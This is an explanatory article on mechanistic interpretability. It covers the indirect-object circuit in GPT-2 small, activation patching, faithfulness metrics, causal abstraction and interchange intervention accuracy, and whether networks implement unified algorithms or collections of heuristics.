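# Approximate Implementation of Algorithms in Trained Neural Networks

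## Circuits, algorithms and how researchers look inside a network

A neural network is a computer program that engineers design only in outline. An automatic process called training then adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs are good. Anyone with access to the weights can read them, but reading them does not explain how the network arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. The paper uses researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program.

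Researchers often conclude that a network "implements" an algorithm, meaning a step-by-step procedure, but the match is rarely exact. The network may follow the procedure on nearly all inputs and depart from it on a few. It may also reach the same answers using a different procedure, in which case the claim is wrong even if the answers are correct.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a particular input.

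Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head gives a weight to every token up to that point and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. Researchers say the head "attends to" the tokens with high weights. It sets the weights by comparing a "query" from the receiving position with a "key" from each token's position. The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, which each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a fixed nonlinear function. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers seldom learn much by labelling neurons one at a time.

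Heads and MLPs communicate through the residual stream, a running total that each position carries from layer to layer. Every component reads the total and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the list of numbers for the original token, and Attn_k and MLP_k are what the heads and the MLP of layer k added. Because the contributions add up, an experimenter can remove or replace one of them and leave the rest of the sum alone. Nearly every experiment in this field depends on that.

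After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable.

### Three levels of description

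None of these parts looks like a step in a procedure, so it helps to describe the parts and the procedure separately. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. The computational level covers the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical system that carries out the procedure. Marr used a cash register as an example, which the teaching page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* explains in more detail. The register computes sums, so the theory of addition describes it at the computational level. Its procedure is to add the last digits first and carry when the result exceeds nine, and its hardware is wires and transistors. A different register could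 solve the same problem without carrying, by looking up the total in a stored list of every possible pair of prices.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that people already know essentially everything, formally speaking, about a neural network's implementation level, which is matrix multiplication on known chips with known weights. They don't know the procedure the network follows, which is the reverse of a scientist's usual position. The paper also separates two ways in which an explanation can fit a network. It can produce the same outputs, or its intermediate steps can match the network's intermediate activations. A claim that a network implements an algorithm requires the steps to match, and the stored list of prices shows why matching totals would not be enough.

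Mixing up the levels has caused disagreements. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews conflicting analyses of networks that add numbers "around a clock face", and attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that ignored the level of description. Two networks can differ in their wiring and still be alike at a more abstract level. The term "algorithmic alignment" can also cause confusion because it has an older meaning. Xu and colleagues used it in 2019 for how well a network's architecture suits the structure of the algorithm it is supposed to learn.

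### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is the subset of a network's components that accounts for most of its performance on one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied example in a language model. This early work examined GPT-2 small, a very small model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It is valuable now largely because other researchers have gone back to test it so often.

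The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues built 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them, with an average difference of 3.56. They proposed that it does so in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
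2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Three groups of attention heads correspond to these steps, though not quite one to one. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") use this information to change the queries of the name mover heads, so that they attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend to the other name and copy it towards the output, which raises its logit.

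The full circuit is more complicated than the three-step procedure, with 26 heads in seven classes. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name by a second route. Negative name mover heads lower the right answer's logit, which perhaps keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else began copying the name. They called these backup name mover heads. The three-step procedure includes neither the negative heads nor the backup heads, so at best it summarizes what most of the circuit does.

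### Patching, ablation and the faithfulness score

Researchers find evidence for such a circuit by intervening on the network. The main technique is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two sentences, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this across the network shows which components matter. Researchers also call the technique an interchange intervention, particularly when they use it to compare a network with a proposed algorithm.

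The pair of sentences determines what the experiment can detect. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate components that deal with language but miss those that deal with landmarks. Putting activations from a normal run into a spoiled run tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while putting spoiled activations into a normal run tests whether it is *necessary*. A component can be sufficient without being necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, spoiling only one of them changes nothing, and a careless experimenter would conclude that neither is involved. The backup heads in GPT-2 small create this kind of problem.

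Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of exchanging it. The crude version sets the activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual one. Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, which fixed each activation at its average over similar sentences with three different names. That average keeps the sentence's grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. To test the circuit, they ablated every attention head outside it and left the MLPs in place. The average logit difference changed by 0.46 from its original 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

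Later work usually normalises this measure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))

where m is the average logit difference and "empty" means the network with all its components ablated. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the whole network scores 4.0, the empty one 1.0 and the circuit 3.4. The normalised faithfulness is (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8. The plain ratio, 3.4 / 4.0, would have been 0.85, because it gives the circuit credit for a baseline that is there without it. A score of 1 means that the circuit's average equals the network's.

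An average faithfulness score can hide large differences between sentences. Suppose the network scores 4.0 on each of two sentences, while the circuit scores 6.4 on one and 0.4 on the other. The circuit's average is 3.4 and its faithfulness is 0.85, yet it resembles the network on neither sentence. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the indirect object circuit and found a wide spread between individual sentences. The score also depended on seemingly minor choices of method. When they ablated connections between components instead of whole components, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median rose well above 100%. Because a faithfulness score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit, comparing scores from different methods is risky.

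The most awkward result for the indirect object circuit is that it fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. Under mean ablation, the circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. On the rest it gave the correct name, which makes it a poor account of this particular model even though it does the task well.

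To find what was missing, Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the omitted heads at selected positions. In a fresh test, this raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. They traced one influence to the object that changes hands. Replacing the information about that object in the circuit's internal signals with information about a "snack" restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The three-step procedure describes the usual case well, but it leaves out influences that matter when the decision goes wrong, including the object.

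### A lookup table, a bag of heuristics or a unified algorithm

A network that does well on a task, but that nobody has looked inside yet, may have memorised answers, may rely on a bag of faulty heuristics, or may have learned a genuine algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention these main possibilities in passing. Adding two numbers between 0 and 99 is a convenient example.

- A lookup table stores an answer for each of the 10,000 pairs.
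- A bag of heuristics is a large set of narrow rules whose effects add up. One rule raises all even answers when both numbers are even, another raises answers near 100 when both numbers are near 50, and with enough overlapping rules the right answer usually ends up with the highest score.
- A unified algorithm computes the same intermediate quantities for every pair, such as the sum of the last digits and the carry.

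The three could score identically when tested on all 10,000 pairs, but their results would differ on inputs that were not in the training data. The table has no entry for a pair missing from that data. The heuristics will probably handle many missing pairs but fail where too few rules apply or the wrong ones dominate. The algorithm should handle missing pairs as well as familiar ones, and perhaps longer numbers too, though a network with a fixed number of layers can have too few to do all the carrying. Nobody can test a deployed model on every input it will receive, so choosing between these accounts amounts to predicting where it will fail. A network may also combine these methods, and researchers disagree about the criteria for telling them apart.

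A model's behaviour sometimes hints at whether it uses an algorithm. Ku and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4, by now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A clean counting procedure should do about equally well on both. But a sound count followed by a bias towards common numbers could produce the same pattern, so the answers alone can't rule out an algorithm.

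Even a plausible algorithm with a circuit behind it can mispredict what a network does. Suppose the words "Mary was happy" are inserted in the earlier example between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names now occur twice, so step 2 of the proposed procedure removes them both and leaves nothing to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 200 sentences of this kind in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The model still favoured the right name, with an average logit difference of 2.12, or about 89% against 11% between the two names. The difference was 3.48 on ordinary sentences, so the model did worse, but not nearly as badly as the procedure implies. The procedure had already led Wang and colleagues to try similar sentences, and they found the wrong name ahead in 23% of them, up from 0.7%.

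The circuit on its own did better than the whole model on the doubled names, with a logit difference of 2.72. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the published circuit keeps the connections that flag the second "John" as a duplicate and cuts those that would flag a second "Mary". The ablation therefore helped produce the right answer on the new sentences. When they searched for a circuit on these sentences directly, they found the same 26 heads with ten more connections, and a logit difference of 1.62, below the model's own. The three-step description of the heads' roles did not carry over to the new sentences.

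## Formal definitions of exact and approximate implementation

The three-step procedure for GPT-2 small summarizes most of what one circuit does. To quantify "most", researchers need a definition of a perfect match and a way to measure departures from it. They usually take both from the theory of causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm when changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the algorithm.

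### Causal models and exact transformation

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires describing both in the same form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule that computes its value from those of other variables. A network's variables are its activations, and its weights determine the rules. An algorithm's variables are its inputs, its output and the intermediate quantities it computes, such as the carry digit in addition.

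Their running example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the two pairs show the same relation. Two squares followed by two stars get a "yes", and so do a square and a circle followed by a star and a moon, because both pairs differ. Two squares followed by a star and a moon get a "no". An obvious algorithm has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

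- P is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- Q is 1 if the last two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- R, the answer, is 1 ("yes") if P equals Q, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

An intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value. If an experimenter holds Q at 1, the last two inputs no longer affect R, which then depends only on P. Feeding in an input is also an intervention, since it sets the input variables.

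Now call the network L, for low-level model, and the algorithm H, for high-level model. H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i on an agreed list. The symbols mean the following:

- L_i is the network with intervention i in force, and Run(L_i) is the full set of values that its variables then take.
- τ (tau) translates a full set of network values into a full set of values for the algorithm's variables.
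- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.
- Run(H_ω(i)) is the full set of values in the algorithm with the translated intervention in force.

An experimenter can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result with τ, or translate the intervention with ω and run the algorithm. The two results must always agree. In addition, τ must reach every state of the algorithm, and ω must reach every listed intervention on it, so that the test covers the whole algorithm. Interventions on intermediate variables matter most here, because they could distinguish a cash register that adds by carrying from one that looks up totals.

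### Grouping neurons into variables

Nothing so far restricts τ. The most natural restriction is to give each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and a separate map from that group's activations to the variable's values. The comparison leaves out any neurons that belong to no group. If the equation holds for such a τ, the algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every such grouping breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values that make no difference.

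Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand to show this at work on the two-pairs task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron applies the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The first hidden layer computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

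At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, so their sum is the absolute difference within the first pair. Call it A = |x1 − x2|, and let B = |x3 − x4| be the difference within the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(A − B), ReLU(B − A), A and B. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

y = ReLU(|A − B| − 0.99(A + B)).

An output of zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no". The last two weights must be negative, because with +0.99 the output would be zero only when both pairs matched, and the result would wrongly be "no" whenever both pairs differed. The formula in *Causal Abstraction* for a larger version of the network has the same minus signs.

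| A | B | Correct answer | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 |

The network is therefore right on all 16 binary inputs. For the internal match, we assign h1 and h2 to P, h3 and h4 to Q, and y to R, and we ignore the second hidden layer. P counts as 1 when h1 = h2, which happens only when both are zero.

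An interchange intervention, or activation patch, tests this grouping by copying activations from a run on one input, the *source*, into a run on another, the *base*. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), where the first pair matches and the second does not. The network outputs 0.01, or "no". Suppose the source is (0, 1, 0, 0), where h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. Copying these two activations into the base run makes A equal to 1 while B stays at 1, so the output drops to 0, or "yes". In the algorithm, the same exchange sets P to 0 while Q stays at 0, and the answer also becomes "yes". The network and the algorithm also agree for all other pairs of binary inputs, so the match is exact.

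The correspondence between network and algorithm would break if the experimenter could set h1 and h2 to any values. For example, no input makes both equal 1, but if the experimenter sets them that way, they map to P = 1, a matching pair. The next layer then adds them and gets A = 2. If the second pair matches, the network outputs 0.02, "no", where the algorithm gives "yes". Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this by limiting constructive abstraction to activations that the network reaches on some input. A researcher can then check every case in a toy network. The larger version in *Causal Abstraction* handles three shapes, which makes 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source for each intermediate variable, and 531,441 triples when both variables change at once. The paper comes with code that verifies the correspondence.

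### An exact match that fails on new inputs

The network accepts any numbers, including ones that nobody considered when choosing the weights. Suppose the inputs can be fractions and the task stays the same. If exactly one pair matches, say A = 0, the output is ReLU(B − 0.99B) = 0.01B, which is above zero, so the network still correctly answers "no". If both pairs match, the output is zero and the network correctly answers "yes".

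The trouble comes when both pairs differ. The correct answer is "yes", so y should be zero, which requires |A − B| ≤ 0.99(A + B). Let A be the larger difference. The network is wrong when

A − B > 0.99A + 0.99B

0.01A > 1.99B

A > 199B.

The network fails when one difference is more than 199 times the other. On the input (0, 1, 0.5, 0.504), A is 1 and B is 0.004, so the output is 0.996 − 0.99396, or about 0.002. The network's answer is therefore "no", although both pairs differ. If the last input were 0.51 instead of 0.504, the answer would be correct.

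A different weight would only move the boundary. If the last two weights are −(1 − ε), where ε is 0.01 in the example, the same steps put the boundary at a ratio of (2 − ε)/ε, so a smaller ε moves it further out. At ε = 0 the boundary disappears, but the output is always zero and the network classifies every input as "yes". So no choice of ε works for every real input, even though the wiring follows the algorithm closely.

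How serious this is depends on the inputs. If all four are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the calculated failure rate is about 0.7%. The same weights therefore give an exact implementation on binary inputs and an approximate one on fractions. The low failure rate also makes the network look better than it is. Two random fractions are almost never equal, so "yes" is almost always correct, and a network that always answered "yes" would make almost no errors.

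### Rotations and distributed alignment search

Someone who builds a network by hand can give each variable its own neurons. Training rarely does, and a single variable usually ends up spread over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a network that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees:

y1 = 0.94x1 + 0.34x2

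y2 = −0.34x1 + 0.94x2

Neither neuron represents x1 alone, so patching either one changes a mixture of the two inputs. Rotating the pair (y1, y2) back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 as separate coordinates. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 in these coordinates means adding 0.94 to the first neuron and subtracting 0.34 from the second.

A re-description like this, which maps every state of the network to exactly one state in new coordinates and back again, is a *translation*. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some permitted translation. They leave open which translations to permit, and the choice matters a good deal.

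Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds one by trial and correction. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. The search starts from some initial rotation and repeats these steps:

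1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate the layer's activations in both runs.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to one variable from the source run into the base run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
3. Make the same exchange in the algorithm and take its output as the target.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network gives the target a higher probability.

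The search changes only the rotation, not the network's weights. The researcher then tests the rotation on pairs of inputs that were not used in the search. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on the two-pairs task. No direct grouping of its neurons matched the algorithm, but they found a match after rotating one hidden layer.

The search optimizes only for agreement with an algorithm that the researcher chose beforehand. It returns the rotation that gives the highest agreement, even if that agreement is poor. The score therefore matters, as do the scores the search would have produced for a wrong algorithm or an untrained network.

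### Measuring an approximate match

Exact transformation either holds or fails, and in a large trained network it practically always fails somewhere. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define an *approximate transformation*, which gives the match a number:

S_{i∼P} [ Sim( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) ) ]

Inside the outer brackets are the two sides of the earlier equation. The definition adds three ingredients, and the researcher has to choose each of them:

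- Sim is a measure of how similar, or how far apart, the two results are.
- P is a probability distribution over interventions, and describes which ones to expect and how often.
- S is a statistic that boils all the comparisons down to one number, such as their average.

These choices can completely change the conclusion. One example in the paper reduces to comparing the last digit of a sum with the sum of the two last digits. For 12 + 13, both are 5. For 17 + 15, the first is 2 and the second is 12, because the first drops the carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to ten or more, and each of those gives an error of exactly 10. The same two models therefore have an average error of 4.5, which is the paper's figure, a largest error of 10, and exact agreement on 55% of pairs.

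*Approximate Causal Abstractions* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) proposes measuring approximation by the largest error, so an algorithm approximates a system to within some distance only if no intervention produces a larger discrepancy. This is stricter than using the average error, because a single bad case can break the bound, while the average can stay small if large errors are rare enough.

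Interpretability researchers mostly use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching interchange interventions. Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they do not, and S is the mean. If base and source are always the same input, no activation changes and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Researchers score only the output, even though the claim concerns intermediate steps, because they usually define the maps in a way that guarantees the intermediate values agree. They stipulate that whatever activations a group of neurons has on an input represent the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. A mistake in this stipulation can show up only later in the computation, after the activations are copied into a run on a different base input.

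### Perfect answers with an IIA of 81.25%

A network can answer every question correctly and still fail this test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network computes "and": it should output True only if both inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden neurons are

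h1 = 0.45x1 + 0.05x2

h2 = 0.05x1 + 0.5x2

and it outputs True if h1 + h2 − 1 is above zero.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

All four answers are right. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then combines them. The alignment pairs the first variable with h1 and the second with h2.

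Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and the first variable is exchanged. The algorithm now has "true" in both places and outputs True. The network has h1 = 0.45 from the source and h2 = 0.50 from the base, which gives −0.05, so it outputs False. Each neuron relies on a small contribution from the other input, which the exchange removes.

There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source and two variables to exchange, so there are 32 interventions. If an output of exactly zero counts as False, the two models' outputs differ on six of them, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

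The network agrees with the algorithm on 26 of the 32 interventions, but in 24 of those the algorithm outputs False. The algorithm outputs True after the other eight interventions, and the network agrees on only two of them. In both, base and source are the same input, so the intervention changes nothing. A network that always output False would have scored 75%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues write that a higher IIA gives people more justification for reasoning about the algorithm in place of the network. That is reasonable as a general rule, but here an IIA of 81.25% gives very little justification.

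They then repair the network with their method, interchange intervention training, which adjusts the weights so that the network's output after an exchange matches the algorithm's. One update raises the IIA to 100% and leaves the answers to the four ordinary inputs unchanged.

A change of coordinates would have done the job as well. The two formulas for h1 and h2 can be solved for the inputs:

x1 = (0.5h1 − 0.05h2) / 0.2225

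x2 = (0.45h2 − 0.05h1) / 0.2225

If an experimenter exchanges these two quantities instead of the neurons, each exchange is equivalent to giving the original network a different input. The network answers every input correctly, so the IIA rises from 81.25% to 100% with no change to the weights. Whether this network "implements" the algorithm therefore depends on whether the researcher allows a linear translation.

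### Unrestricted mappings make the claim trivial

Less restricted translations can do much more. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that solves the two-pairs task in a single step, from all four inputs at once, and stores the answer in a variable D2. Another variable, D1, records whether the first pair matches but affects nothing. Since the answer is "yes" exactly when P equals Q, a quantity defined as 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise always equals Q. The one-step circuit therefore translates perfectly into the two-step algorithm. But "holding P at 0" now means replacing the rule that computes D2 instead of setting an activation, so the translation contains the step that the circuit lacks.

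Sutter and colleagues prove that such a translation nearly always exists. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could in principle list them one after another. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
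- The network is big enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network for some translation, with perfect IIA over all interchange interventions. The paper proves that the second assumption holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores numerical rounding.

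The proof works because the translation can be arbitrarily complex. Each input produces distinct activations, so one can choose new coordinates in which each coordinate alone identifies the input. Any quantity that the algorithm might compute can then be recovered from any coordinate. Interchange interventions mix coordinates from different runs, creating combinations that never occur naturally. The translation can therefore map each combination to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, and there are enough such activations to use different ones for each combination. In effect, the translation stores the right answer to every intervention, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of extreme overfitting.

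A proof that a map exists doesn't show how to find one, so experiments searched for three kinds: direct groupings of neurons, linear maps (rotations), and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. The first experiment used a small three-layer network trained on the two-pairs task. The fit to the two-step algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer under linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer under non-linear maps. The most complex maps also reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

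They then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on the indirect object task. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names recur. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of all four sizes, including two that do not learn the task even after full training. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained larger model.

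For one algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. This algorithm solves the two-pairs task by copying the first input into a variable and computing the rest in one step. The non-linear map couldn't fit its training set of 1,280,000 interventions, though it fitted a set of 1,000 almost perfectly. The information was there, but the map was probably too small to extract it. Geiger, Harding and Icard later cite these experiments as evidence that suitable maps are strikingly hard to learn, but that describes this one algorithm, and for most of the others a map was too easy to learn.

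The best argument for restricting the maps comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues used a logical task with two equivalent solutions, "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)". They trained one network to follow the first solution internally and another to follow the second. With linear maps, each network's IIA was almost 100% for its own algorithm in the layer where training had placed it. For the other algorithm, IIA was about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both networks fitted both algorithms almost perfectly, so IIA could no longer be used to tell which algorithm a network followed.

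Testing on new inputs can also help distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. In the main Pythia experiment, the same names could appear in the interventions used to train the map and those used to test it. When the test used entirely new names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Its earlier success on random weights apparently depended on the test names also appearing in its training data.

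The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, but some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time) that mark an item's position in a list by the size of its activations. A search limited to linear maps would miss a variable stored this way, and researchers would wrongly reject the algorithm. However, Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a clear case of a non-linearly stored causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps can also lead researchers to wrongly accept an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA under a linear map sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy, so the map may have been learning part of the task itself.

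They know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept even the unrestricted definition as a minimal account of implementation, since it guarantees control over the network in principle, and treat the further demands as conditions on a good explanation. On either view, an IIA means little unless the class of allowed maps is also reported.

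### Several explanations can fit one network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one.

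They began with circuits and found 85 different ones that each computed the function perfectly without the rest of the network. Then they started from the other end, with two algorithms:

- Check that at least one input is true, check that they are not both true, and require both conditions.
- Check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is, and accept either.

The two algorithms compute different intermediate quantities. Méloux and colleagues looked for each algorithm in groups of neurons and found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Each algorithm fitted the network perfectly in more than one place. By the usual criteria, all of these explanations are equally correct.

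The task is surely part of the reason. "Exclusive or" has only four distinct inputs, apart from noise the experimenters added, so two algorithms have little room to disagree. A richer task would rule out more candidates, but a larger network also has far more groups of neurons in which to find one, too many to list. A researcher who tests a single algorithm on a large model and reports a high IIA has shown that the algorithm fits, but nobody knows whether a rival would fit equally well until someone tests it.

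## What separates a single algorithm from a collection of heuristics

A unified algorithm and a bag of heuristics sound like opposites, but one network can fit both descriptions, as an invented example shows.

### Adding by remainders

Suppose a network adds two whole numbers whose sum is below 105, and gives each possible answer from 0 to 104 a score. It has three detectors. One finds the sum's remainder after division by 3 and adds a point to every answer with that remainder, and the others do the same for 5 and 7. For 47 + 35, the remainders are 1, 2 and 5:

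- The detector for 3 adds a point to 1, 4, 7 and so on, 35 answers in all.
- The detector for 5 adds a point to 2, 7, 12 and so on, 21 answers in all.
- The detector for 7 adds a point to 5, 12, 19 and so on, 15 answers in all.

Only 82 gets three points. The detectors can do this without computing the sum. For example, 47 and 35 both leave 2 when divided by 3, and 2 + 2 = 4, which leaves 1, so their sum must also leave 1.

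Each detector alone is an unreliable heuristic, since nearly all the answers it raises are wrong. Together, the detectors always identify the right answer because of the Chinese remainder theorem. Two numbers with the same remainders modulo 3, 5 and 7 differ by a multiple of all three, and therefore by a multiple of 105, which is impossible for two different numbers between 0 and 104. The network adds up narrow rules, and it also computes these three remainders for every input.

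The guarantee comes from how the detectors combine. If detectors for 6 and 9 replaced those for 5 and 7, each would still give a correct remainder, but the pattern of remainders would repeat every 18 numbers, so the answer 82 would tie with 10, 28, 46, 64 and 100.

The guarantee also depends on the range. If the two numbers can be anything from 0 to 99, sums go up to 198, and 187 has the same remainders as 82. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 8,930 have two top-scoring answers, so a network that picked between them at random would be right about 55% of the time overall. A range detector solves this by roughly estimating the sum and favouring the nearer candidate. The candidates are always 105 apart, so an estimate that is off by 50 is good enough. A detector for odd and even sums would also work, because 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, which is more than the largest sum. Both detectors do the same job,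 even though the range detector looks like a crude patch and the odd-even detector looks like part of an elegant method.

Researchers have found remainder-like procedures in real networks, and whether these count as a single algorithm or a collection of heuristics can also depend on the level of description. The detector for 7 might be just a stored table of all 49 pairs of remainders. The network would then run an exact algorithm at the level of remainders and use a lookup table one level down.

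Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, similarly argues that one program can implement several algorithms, some more detailed than others. The example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One textbook version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and another takes the remainder in a single step. A program that subtracts implements both versions, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder, while a program that finds the remainder another way implements only the second.

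### What each account predicts

Once a researcher has fixed the level of description, the two accounts lead to different expectations.

| What to examine | Unified algorithm | Bag of heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate quantities | The same for every input | Different for different inputs |
| Parts of the network in use | Mostly the same for every input | Vary with the input |
| Number of rules as the input range grows | Grows slowly or not at all | Grows with the range |
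| Damage from removing one part | Affects most inputs | Affects the inputs that the part covers |
| Errors | Follow from the step that went wrong | Cluster where too few rules apply |
| Inputs beyond the training range | Correct, up to a limit set by the network's size | Increasingly wrong |

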